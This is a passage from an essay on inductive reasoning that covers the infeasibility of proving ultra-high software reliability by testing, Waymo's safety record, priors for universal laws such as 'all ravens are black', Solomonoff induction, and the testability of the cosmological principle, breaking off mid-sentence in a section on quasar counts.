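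Demonstrating this rate with the zero-failure bound would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The average wait for the first failure would be over 1.1 million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

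Engineers normally repair the faults they find, so the program should improve as testing goes on. Reliability-growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after one repair to under 0.1 per cent after six. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and that the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it lowers the failure rate less. A repair may also introduce a new fault.

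Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If it receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrinks to about 16 months. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt may then be whether the simulator is accurate and the program that marks the answers is correct. They also argue that how much testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available, so there is no single fixed limit.

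### The driverless-car case

Road deaths are rare per mile, so driverless cars raise the same problem in a milder form. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

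That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the cars went on sale.

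Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles and were adding about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the fleet passed 275 million miles within about a week.

But those miles included at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

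With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no more than one death only 5 per cent of the time. Over the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, such a fleet would have about three deaths on average, but no more than one about 21 per cent of the time. Any other deaths involving Waymo cars would raise the requirement further. (*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several estimates of billions of miles for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for such small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.)

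Injuries are common enough to give a much clearer result. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, those rates give about 180 crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers. Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but chance could not plausibly explain a gap of this size.

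Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is marginal next to the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The small share would not matter if the miles were a random sample of American driving. The better objection is that they are not a random sample. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. About nine-tenths of the miles driven by March 2026 were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers seldom meet snow. The national death rate includes country roads and winter storms.

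Empty cars also complicate comparisons of deaths per mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants who could die in a crash, so it would have fewer deaths per mile than a car driven by a person, even if it drove no better.

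The mileage does not refute Kalra and Paddock either. They asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before putting its cars into service, but Waymo collected most of this evidence while running a taxi business.

### Using evidence from before the test

None of these calculations uses anything that was known before testing began. Someone with good prior evidence should need fewer tests, and Littlewood and Strigini show how many fewer. Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

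((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe the observer's prior. For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After 1,000 clean hours, this observer should think it equally likely that the system will fail within the next 1,000 hours and that it will not.

A larger *b* counts as extra hours of failure-free operation. An observer with *a* = 1 and *b* = 999,000 can watch the system run without failure for 1,000 hours and then give it an even chance of running for another million. But 99.9 per cent of the hours behind that estimate come from the prior. The prior therefore needs evidence at least as good as the testing it replaces.

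*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such evidence when it exists, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A cautious bound can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a hospital has done a new operation 50 times without a death and treats the 6 per cent bound as the operation's risk. The hospital will then reject it in favour of an old operation that is known to kill 2 per cent of patients, even if everything surgeons know about the new technique suggests that it is safer.

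The battery maker may have good evidence of this sort. If the same machines and materials have produced twenty earlier batches, and large random samples from all of them had very few duds, a few hundred tests may be enough to check that nothing has gone wrong with the new batch. This assumes that the new batch is like the old ones, which the maker can support with production records but not by choosing batteries at random from the new batch.

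For complex software such evidence is harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds:

- A similar program may have run well for years, but there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.
- The developer may have a good record. If ten out of ten earlier products met the requirement, and we knew nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. That leaves a one in twelve chance that it won't.
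- A mathematical proof may establish that the program does what its specification requires. The proof could contain a mistake, and the specification could leave out something that happens in the real world.
- Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. Software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events and not because of too much of any one thing, so there is often no equivalent test.

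Several of these are better than one, but Littlewood and Strigini do not think the improvement comes close to one failure in a billion hours. In their 2011 article they complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. An engineer would need those figures to turn a proof into a prior.

Waymo's record on serious injuries is prior evidence about deaths. If deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, the cars are probably much less deadly than human drivers on the roads they use, and it would be silly to ignore this while waiting for them to drive 435 million miles. The assumption is plausible because many fatal crashes differ from serious ones only in speed or luck. It would fail if the software had a fault that hardly ever caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did, because that fault would barely affect the injury figures.

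## Whether finitely many cases can make a law about infinitely many probable

A random sample with no failures limits how common exceptions can be, but the law that all ravens are black allows none. If ravens go on hatching forever, the law covers infinitely many birds. Finitely many black ravens can't prove it, but they might still make it probable.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose we draw ravens at random from a very large population in which a fixed proportion *θ* is black, and we know nothing about *θ*. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, following Thomas Bayes, represented this ignorance by a uniform prior, which makes *θ* as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. If we knew *θ*, the chance that the first *n* ravens are all black would be *θ*^*n*. Averaging this over all values of *θ* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n* + 1).

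The chance of *n* + *m* black ravens in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that the next *m* ravens are all black, once we have seen *n* black ones:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For a single further raven, this is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the *rule of succession*. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, recounts how Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Laplace believed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

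After 1,000 black ravens, the formula gives these results:

| Further ravens | Probability that all of them are black |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001/1,002, or 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,001/2,001, or 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001/1,001,001, or 0.1% |

As *m* grows without limit, the probability goes to zero. So someone who reasons this way is almost sure about the next raven but gives the law a probability of zero.

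The problem also arises for large finite populations. If there are *N* ravens and we have seen *n*, all black, the probability that every raven is black is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). If we have seen 1,000 ravens out of a million, that is 0.1 per cent, and to reach 95 per cent we would have to see about 95 per cent of all ravens. Hutter objects that this contradicts scientific practice, because people have looked at a tiny fraction of the world's ravens and think that is enough.

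### Why the evidence cannot help

The uniform prior spreads its probability over infinitely many values of *θ*, so any single value has probability zero, including *θ* = 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a law after the evidence is

prior × (probability of the evidence if the law is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence).

If the prior is zero, the result is zero too, however many black ravens we see.

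The same 1,000 ravens strongly support slightly weaker claims. The probability that at least 99 per cent of ravens are black rises to 1 − 0.99^1001, which is over 99.99 per cent. The probability that at least 99.7 per cent are black is about 95 per cent, in line with the zero-failure bound. Anyone who needs only a rate can therefore use the uniform prior.

A prior that gives a law probability zero is a strange way to represent ignorance about it. If "all ravens are black" has probability zero, then "some raven is not black" has probability one, so a person with this prior is certain, before seeing any ravens, that an endless series of them will include one that is not black.

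### Carnap's retreat to the next case

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap reached the same result in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), where he tried to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In the simplest case, with *N* ravens and one property, the number of black ravens can be anything from 0 to *N*. Carnap gave each of these *N* + 1 possibilities the same prior probability, so "all are black" starts at 1/(*N* + 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he defined probabilities for an infinite domain as the limit of those for larger and larger finite domains. This limit is zero for the law that all ravens are black.

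Carnap also considered giving the same prior to every possible assignment of colours to individual ravens, which looks just as fair. He rejected this because nobody who did so could learn from experience. After seeing 100 black ravens, they would still put the chance that the next is black at one half.

Carnap accepted that laws have probability zero and argued that it doesn't matter. An engineer designing a bridge may call the laws of mechanics very reliable. Carnap thought she means that this bridge will conform to them, and that she would not bet on their holding without exception throughout space and time. He therefore measured a law's reliability by the probability that the next case will conform to it, which he called *instance confirmation*. This can come close to one even in an infinite universe. He concluded that laws are "not indispensable for making predictions", since we can go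 directly from past cases to the next one.

This answer works well for someone building one bridge, but less well for Carnap's further suggestion that the engineer might mean every bridge anyone builds in the next thousand years. On his method, confidence that there will be no exception falls as future cases come to outnumber past ones, as in the table above. If the engineer would bet on the law for a million further cases, Carnap's method doesn't explain why she should.

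### Popper's argument

Karl Popper argued that universal laws in an infinite universe always have probability zero. He treated a law as an infinite list of statements, one for each case. Bruce Langtry sets out the argument in steps, which amount to the following:

1. The probability that *n* cases all conform is the probability that the first does, times the probability that the second does given the first, and so on.
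2. The cases are independent, so each of these factors is just the probability that the case in question conforms.
3. This probability is the same for every case. Call it *p*, so that *n* cases all conform with probability *p*^*n*.
4. Since exceptions are possible, *p* is less than 1, and *p*^*n* goes to zero as *n* grows.

Even if each case independently has a 0.999 probability of conforming to a law, the chance that 10,000 cases all conform is only about 1 in 22,000. *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* notes that if the argument is sound, Bayesians cannot explain how evidence confirms laws. It then challenges two of the argument's three assumptions.

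The second step seems to me the weakest place to rest such a large conclusion.

If the cases are independent, observing a thousand black ravens does not change the chance that the next one is black. Carnap had rejected independence because it rules out learning from experience in this way. Popper defended it by arguing that any other assumption would go beyond logic. But independence also goes beyond logic, since it is a claim about how ravens are related to one another.

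However, a law about infinitely many cases can still have probability zero when the cases are not independent. In Laplace's raven example, each black raven raises the probability that the next is black, but the probability that all of them are black remains zero.

### Setting aside some probability for the law

The direct remedy is to give the law a positive prior. Suppose we put half of our prior on "all ravens are black" and spread the other half uniformly over the possible proportions, as before. If the law is true, *n* black ravens in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of the law after *n* black ravens is therefore

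(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule gave this figure for the next raven alone, and now it applies to all of them. The two priors give very different answers from the same 1,000 birds:

| After 1,000 black ravens | Uniform prior | Half the prior on "all black" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next is not black | 1 in 1,002 | about 1 in a million |
| Chance that the next million are all black | 0.1% | 99.9% |
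| Chance that all ravens are black | 0 | 99.9% |

The first row shows how a law can keep a positive probability despite infinitely many chances of an exception. With the uniform prior, the chance of an exception after *n* black ravens is 1/(*n* + 2). These chances shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, and an exception is certain eventually. With half the prior on the law, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2)², and the sum is only about 0.64, so an exception may never occur. A single white raven still reduces the law's probability to zero, and after that the two priors give the same probabilities for everything.

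Putting half the prior on one law is easy when there is only one to consider. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys showed how to divide the prior among infinitely many. They argued that the possible laws of physics can be arranged in a list, with the simplest first. We can then give the first law a prior of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every law on the list has a positive prior, and the priors add up to 1.

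Popper objected that simple laws should have lower priors, because they claim more. For example, every straight line is a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "it is a line" cannot be more probable than "it is a line or a curve". That is true, but Wrinch and Jeffreys can compare "the squared term is zero" with "the squared term is not zero". These don't overlap, so the first can be more probable, though logic doesn't require it to be.

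### Hintikka and Holm

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka changed Carnap's system in 1966 so that laws could have positive priors. He started from which kinds of thing exist. Being a raven and being black give four kinds: black ravens, non-black ravens, other black things, and things that are neither. A non-empty universe contains at least one of these kinds, which leaves 15 possible combinations. "All ravens are black" is true in the seven combinations without non-black ravens, so if we give all 15 the same prior, the law has a prior of 7/15, however large the universe is.

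Once we have seen the three permitted kinds, only two combinations remain possible, one with non-black ravens and one without. As observations accumulate without a non-black raven, the probability of the combination without them approaches one. Hintikka also included a parameter for caution. Raising it lowers the law's prior probability, so the law needs more evidence, and setting it to infinity gives the law a probability of zero, as in Carnap's system.

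Ruurik Holm tried to keep more of Carnap's approach. Carnap had later described a family of methods that differ in a number *λ*. The larger *λ* is, the more slowly experience changes our expectations. With two colours, the chance that the next raven is an exception after *n* black ravens is (*λ*/2)/(*n* + *λ*), and *λ* = 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any fixed *λ* above zero, these chances again add up to infinity.

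In *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, Holm (2009) introduced a correction rule that adjusts the method itself as evidence comes in. In *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, Holm (2013) showed that under this rule both an endless stream of uniform evidence and the corresponding law have positive probability. Such a rule could, for example, make *λ* fall in proportion to 1/*n* during a run of black ravens. The chance of an exception would then fall roughly as 1/*n*², which is fast enough for the law to have positive probability.

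Holm's second proposal, for laws of the form "all Xs are Ys", assumes that a significant part of the domain consists of things that are not Xs and so cannot be exceptions. He thinks we can often justify this as an "other things being equal" assumption. Both proposals derive a positive prior for the law instead of simply declaring it, but they derive it from a choice of rule or a claim about the unobserved part of the domain, neither of which comes from the ravens we have seen.

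### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964. It uses a hypothetical computer that can run any program, with each binary digit of the program chosen by a coin flip. A particular program of 10 digits has probability 1/2^10, and one of 1,000 digits has probability 1/2^1000. Solomonoff's prior for a series of observations is the probability that the computer's output begins with that series.

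This favours simple series, meaning those with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the series. "Print 'black' for ever" is a short program, so an endless run of black ravens has a positive prior. A million random colours usually have no description much shorter than the list itself.

Hutter defends Solomonoff's prior partly by what it guarantees. Suppose someone gives an endless run of black ravens the prior probability *w*, and the ravens are in fact all black. Over the whole endless series, the probabilities this person gives to an exception at each step add up to at most ln(1/*w*), which is about 6.9 for *w* = 1/1,000. Solomonoff's prior offers a guarantee of this type for every series that a computer could generate. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) even say that one can argue that the problem of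 formalising optimal inductive inference is solved.

Hutter acknowledges that no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so people have to approximate it. The prior also depends on which computer we imagine. Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that changing the computer changes the complexity of any series by at most a constant. But if that constant is 20 binary digits, a prior probability can change by a factor of about a million, and predictions from short series can be arbitrary. Hutter's remedy is to put all our scientific knowledge in front of the new observations, so that the series is no longer short. This is sensible, but much of the support then comes from that knowledge and not from the prior.

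Oddly, the method also assigns a higher probability to exceptions at numbers with short descriptions. After a long run of sunrises, it gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a nearby day whose number has no such short description.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, applied Solomonoff induction to the law that all ravens are black. If the law is true and a computable process generates the observations, its probability approaches one, but extremely slowly. The remaining doubt after *n* ravens eventually exceeds 1/log *n*, 1/log log *n* and any other computable quantity that shrinks to zero. This is because a short program can generate a sequence such as "black for the first 10^(10^100) ravens, then white", so that hypothesis has an appreciable prior, and nobody will ever see enough ravens to refute it. Predictions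 about the next raven improve much faster, because most such hypotheses also predict a black one.

More surprisingly, a black raven can lower the probability that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter give an example with three main hypotheses about what we will observe:

- an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens (prior 1/2);
- an endless series of black ravens (prior 1/4);
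- one black raven, followed by an endless series of ravens that are not black (prior just under 1/4).

The first two hypotheses are compatible with the law, so the law begins with a probability of about 75 per cent. If the first thing we see is a black raven, the first hypothesis is false and the other two are about equally likely, so the law's probability falls to about 50 per cent.

Leike and Hutter prove that, with Solomonoff's original prior, the probability that all ravens are black drops infinitely often even in an endless series of black ravens. Some programs print a certain number of black ravens and then get stuck. Because they never print an exception, their weight counts towards the law until another raven appears and rules them out. Normalising the prior removes the weight of these programs, and the probability then drops only finitely often in any computable series that fits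 the law.

This effect can occur without unusual computers. Leike and Hutter repeat an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely at first, and we draw a bird at random and it is a black raven. We are now about ten times as likely to be in the second world, where the law is false, so the law's probability falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. A case that fits a law therefore supports it only if we were more likely to find that case with the law true than with it false.

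### The infinite lottery

If there are infinitely many ravens, we can't avoid priors simply by drawing a random sample from all that will ever exist, because we first have to say what "random" means. Suppose the ravens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has the same chance of selection. If that chance is above zero, the chances for enough ravens add up to more than one. If it is zero, the chances for all the ravens add up to zero, even though some raven must be selected.

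The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's solution was to give each raven a chance of zero and drop the rule for adding infinitely many chances. Others have proposed giving each raven an infinitely small chance. Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that neither repair is enough. The chances in a fair lottery should not depend on how we number the tickets. Even and odd numbers should therefore have the same chance, since we can swap their labels one for one. But we can also relabel the tickets so that the odd numbers go to 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the even numbers to all the rest. A quarter of the tickets, in the original order, must then have the same chance as the other three-quarters. Norton concludes that the chances in such a lottery are not probabilities.

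The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that an infinite set has no such properties until we specify how it arises as the limit of finite ones. Norton thinks this excludes real scientific problems, such as cosmological theories with infinitely many "pocket universes" in no preferred order. They agree, however, that having infinitely many ravens does not by itself determine what proportion is black, which is what matters for sampling them. Suppose there are infinitely many black ravens and infinitely many white ones. Half are black if we list them alternately, but 99.9 per cent are black if we list the same birds with 999 black ones before each white one.

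We can choose a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each raven or group of ravens. For instance, raven 1 could have a 1/2 chance of being drawn, raven 2 a 1/4 chance, and so on. Every raven then has a known, non-zero chance of selection, and 1,000 draws without an exception limit the total weight of the exceptions to about 0.3 per cent. But all the ravens after the ninth together weigh less than 0.2 per cent, so they could all be white without exceeding that limit.

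Laplace's calculation needs a measure too, because it assumes that the population has a definite proportion of black ravens and that the chance of drawing a black one equals that proportion. In an infinite population, a proportion of 100 per cent does not rule out a white raven, since one bird among infinitely many may have zero weight. The calculation with half the prior on *θ* = 1 makes it probable that all the ravens in an endless series of observations are black, but it does not cover ravens that nobody could ever draw.

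### Whether a positive prior can be defended

A positive prior for a law is an assumption, and so is a prior of zero. In Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison of induction with deduction, the prior corresponds to the non-logical axioms, which are the premises about a subject that logic does not provide.

The assumption need not be as generous as one half. If we spread the rest of the prior uniformly, *n* black ravens multiply the odds on the law by *n* + 1. After 1,000 black ravens, the results are:

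| Prior for "all ravens are black" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 |

People who start with different positive priors for the law will move closer to agreement as they see more ravens, but someone who starts at zero will stay there.

These figures also depend on the alternatives. A sample of 1,000 birds easily rules out most of the proportions in a uniform prior. If the only alternative to the law is that 99.99 per cent of ravens are black, and we think the two equally likely, 1,000 black ravens raise the law's probability only from 50 to about 52 per cent. If the alternative is "black until the end of this century and white afterwards", they don't raise it at all, because both hypotheses predicted what we saw. This is Goodman's riddle again, and only the prior can make the law more probable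 than this alternative.

One defence of positive priors is that we should not give zero probability to anything that might be true. Hutter traces this idea to the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations. This is a good reason not to exclude a law in advance, but nobody can follow the advice completely. At most two incompatible hypotheses can each have a probability of at least 1/2, at most ten can each have at least 1/10, and so on, so we could arrange all the hypotheses with positive priors in a single list. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every endless sequence of black and white, so most sequences must get zero. Solomonoff leaves out those that no computer could generate, which is reasonable, though other choices are possible.

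A better defence comes from knowledge of the subject. Physicists' theories treat all electrons as alike and have passed many other tests, so physicists can reasonably give a high prior to the law that every electron has the same charge. A modest number of careful measurements may then be enough. Ornithologists know that birds of many species sometimes hatch without pigment, so they should give "all ravens are black" a very low probability, even after seeing a thousand black ravens.

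## When a general claim serves as a principle and not as a tested hypothesis

If a student measures an electron's charge and gets half the usual value, the supervisor tells the student to check the apparatus, and nobody concludes that electrons differ in charge. Physicists are using the law that all electrons have the same charge as a *principle*, a general statement that they take as a premise when interpreting data and do not give up because of a single contrary finding.

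### The argument from infinitely many cases

One might think that every law with infinitely many instances must end up like this. The argument goes as follows:

1. No sample exhausts such a law. However many cases we check, infinitely many remain.
2. Its support must therefore come from an assumption about the unchecked cases, such as the uniformity of nature, which the observations do not supply.
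3. People who hold a law because of such an assumption will use the law to judge observations. When a result conflicts with it, they will blame the result.

In *The Value of Science* (1905), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that physicists can do two things with a well-confirmed experimental law. They can leave it open to revision, in which case better measurements will probably show that it is only approximate. Or they can turn it into a principle by adopting conventions that make it true whatever happens.

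His example was the statement that the stars obey Newton's law of gravitation. We can split this into "gravitation obeys Newton's law" and "gravitation is the only force acting on the stars". The first half then serves as a definition of gravitation, so no observation can refute it. If a star doesn't move as the law predicts, the second half is false because some other force is acting on the star.

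Physicists have treated the conservation of energy similarly. In one kind of radioactive decay, a nucleus emits an electron that should always carry the same energy, but measurements showed that it usually carried less. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy was not conserved in each decay. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle took the missing energy away. Experimenters did not detect this particle, the neutrino, until 1956, and in the meantime most physicists interpreted the measurements by assuming that the energy had gone somewhere.

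The philosopher Imre Lakatos centred his 1970 account of science on this kind of protection. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a *hard core* of statements that its members have decided not to give up. When a prediction fails, they change something in the *protective belt* of other assumptions around the core. For Newton's followers, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier then tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, but nobody found the planet he proposed. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory of gravity.

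Lakatos did not think that protecting a programme's core was always reasonable. Papaioannou (2024) notes in *Circularities in the empirical grounding of the cosmological principle* that Lakatos measured a programme's progress by its ability to make novel predictions.

### Why infinity is not what matters

The claim that all ravens are black covers an unlimited number of birds, yet one white raven refutes it, so the argument from infinity fails.

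The first step is correct, but it shows only that we cannot verify the law. The second applies to finite claims too, since the battery maker also needs a premise about the untested batteries or about how the sample was drawn. The third does not follow from the other two. An ornithologist may rely on an unproved assumption to conclude that all ravens are black and still change her mind when she sees a white one. Poincaré and Lakatos both describe a decision, which people can also make about a claim with very few instances.

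A finite claim can also be impossible to test. For example, "every raven that hatched on this island in 1700 was black" covers perhaps a few dozen birds, but they are all gone and left no record.

A general claim becomes untestable when some of its cases cannot be examined, as with the ravens of 1700, or when people explain away every contrary finding, for instance by insisting that any white bird must be bleached or belong to another species. People can stop explaining findings away, but the first problem remains unless someone finds a way to examine the missing cases. Cosmology has had to deal with both problems.

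### The cosmological principle

The *cosmological principle* is the claim that, on large enough scales, the universe is homogeneous (roughly the same everywhere at any one time) and isotropic (looks roughly the same in every direction). A universe of concentric shells centred on us would look isotropic to us without being homogeneous.

Cosmologists adopted the cosmological principle in the 1930s, when they had very little evidence for it. Karl Popper disliked it for "making of our lack of knowledge a principle of knowing something" (quoted in *Colloquium*, a review of the evidence against the principle by Secrest, von Hausegger and colleagues, 2025). But the principle was very useful because Einstein's equations for gravity are hard to solve in general. If the universe is homogeneous and isotropic, its geometry reduces to one number for the curvature of space and one function for how distances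 grow with time. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, points out that without this simplification the models could not have made predictions to compare with the few observations then available.

The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in his 1972 textbook that he kept to the cosmological principle because it let him use very limited data, not because it was surely correct. If the data would not fit, he would conclude that either this principle or Einstein's principle of equivalence was wrong. He was therefore using the principle to interpret the data, but he had also said what would count against it.

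The claim is meant to hold only "on large enough scales", so evidence can count against it only if its defenders fix the scale. If they don't, they can answer each newly found structure by choosing a larger scale, and the claim has the same form as "every metal has a melting point". Galaxies form clusters, and clusters form superclusters, but Butterfield writes that there seems to be no further clumping above about 300 million light years, a far larger scale than anyone supposed in the 1930s. The claim can be tested at that scale, because the part of the universe we can see contains thousands of regions of that size, enough for a statistical comparison.

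The best-known evidence is the *cosmic microwave background*, radiation that has been travelling since about 400,000 years after the Big Bang. Apart from an effect that astronomers attribute to our own motion, it is the same in all directions to about one part in 100,000. However, we see it from only one place. Ehlers, Geren and Sachs proved in 1968 that an expanding universe is homogeneous if this radiation looks the same in all directions from every point in it. Cosmologists usually extend the observation from our position to every point by assuming another principle, the Copernican principle, which says that our position is not special.

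Hot gas in distant galaxy clusters gives us some information about how the sky looks from elsewhere. The gas scatters some of the background radiation towards us, and if the radiation looked uneven from there, its spectrum would be distorted. Papaioannou finds that tests using the background radiation have ruled out or constrained several rival models, but that a direct and independent check of homogeneity would still need unrealistic idealisations.

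Some tests also assume part of what they are meant to check. In a homogeneous universe, doubling the radius of a large sphere should multiply the number of galaxies in it by eight. The WiggleZ survey, which measured about 200,000 galaxies, reported this pattern on large scales. But Secrest and colleagues object that the largest spheres extended beyond the surveyed volume, and that the researchers filled the missing parts with randomly placed galaxies, as they would be in a homogeneous universe. The filled-in parts cannot count as evidence for the result, though it may still be true.

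### Beyond the horizon

Light travels at a finite speed and the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so we can see only places whose light has had time to reach us. The limit of what we can see is called a *horizon*. The matter that sent out the oldest visible light is now about 45 billion light years away, because space has expanded since then. Because the expansion is accelerating, light leaving sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach us.

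Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, distinguishes the observable universe from the universe as a whole and holds that we cannot test the geometry of what lies beyond the horizon. An exception would be a universe so small that light has already travelled all the way round it. Astronomers would then see the same places in more than one direction. They have searched the background radiation for such repeats and found none.

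Ellis also stresses that there is only one universe. A cosmologist cannot inspect a second one or run this one again from the beginning, whereas a biologist who wonders whether an island's ravens are typical can visit another island.

Butterfield thinks it risky to treat the observable universe as a fair sample, because it may be such a small fraction of the whole. Selection is a bigger problem than size, since we can see only the regions around us, and those beyond the horizon could not have been included in the sample. So even if we observe thousands of similar regions within the horizon, we can't infer any limit on the number of different ones beyond it.

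The philosopher J. B. Manchak has proved how little an observer could rule out even with perfect instruments. One model universe is *observationally indistinguishable* from another if, for every place and time in the first, some place and time in the second has exactly the same past, meaning everything from which a signal could have arrived. An observer in the first universe can then never establish that she is not in the second.

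Butterfield reports theorems by Manchak that build on work by Clark Glymour and David Malament. They show that almost every universe allowed by general relativity is indistinguishable from another with a different overall geometry. The second universe obeys the same local laws, including Einstein's equations, but it is not isotropic everywhere, even if the first one is. The theorems do not cover universes with an event that has the whole of space and time in its past.

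The proof constructs a second universe by cutting and pasting. It copies a patch of the first universe large enough to contain everything that one observer could have seen, and does the same for other observers until the copies cover every possible past. It then joins the patches in a chain so that nothing from outside an observer's own patch can reach her past. Each observer, even an immortal one who keeps looking, sees what she would have seen in the original, but the universe as a whole is different.

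This is Goodman's riddle about green and grue emeralds, with a horizon in place of a date. The same observations fit both a universe that is uniform everywhere and one that is uniform only as far as anyone can see. For emeralds, knowledge of minerals gave us a reason to prefer green. But according to Butterfield, Norton concluded that we are at a loss to justify our preference for the ordinary universe over the patchwork.

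Butterfield argues that even if patchwork universes seem contrived, the way we construct a model is no evidence that its features are rare among the universes general relativity allows. The complaint that they are contrived is better put in terms of priors. Manchak proved that observation cannot exclude the patchwork, but the patchwork may still deserve a lower prior than the plain universe. Anyone who assigns it a lower prior has to defend that choice.

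The cosmological principle would exclude the patchworks, but Butterfield asks what entitles us to use it this way. He finds the appeal to our typical position unconvincing, since observers may be able to exist only in unusual places. Another strategy is to show that almost any early state would have developed into a uniform universe. Charles Misner tried this with his "chaotic cosmology", which most cosmologists regard as a failure. A more popular approach is the theory of inflation, on which a tiny patch of the early universe expanded enormously, which would have smoothed out the part we see. But inflation also suggests that there are extremely distant regions, typically not even approximately homogeneous. So inflation, the leading explanation of the uniformity around us, is if anything a reason to doubt that the principle holds for the universe as a whole.

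Butterfield concludes that the principle is a good idealised description of the observable universe, and that it is very hard to justify beyond it.

### Counting quasars

Within the observable universe, the principle can fail a test, and some astronomers think it has. The background radiation is about one part in a thousand warmer than average in one direction and cooler in the opposite direction. Astronomers call this pattern a *dipole* and attribute it to the solar system's motion at about 370 kilometres a second.

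In 1984 George Ellis and John Baldwin worked out a way to check this explanation. If we are moving, we should count more distant sources ahead of us than behind, for two reasons. Motion makes their positions crowd towards the direction of travel, much as rain seems to come from the front of a moving car. It also makes the sources ahead look slightly brighter, so some that would have been too faint get into the catalogue. In the direction of motion, the count should exceed the average by a fraction

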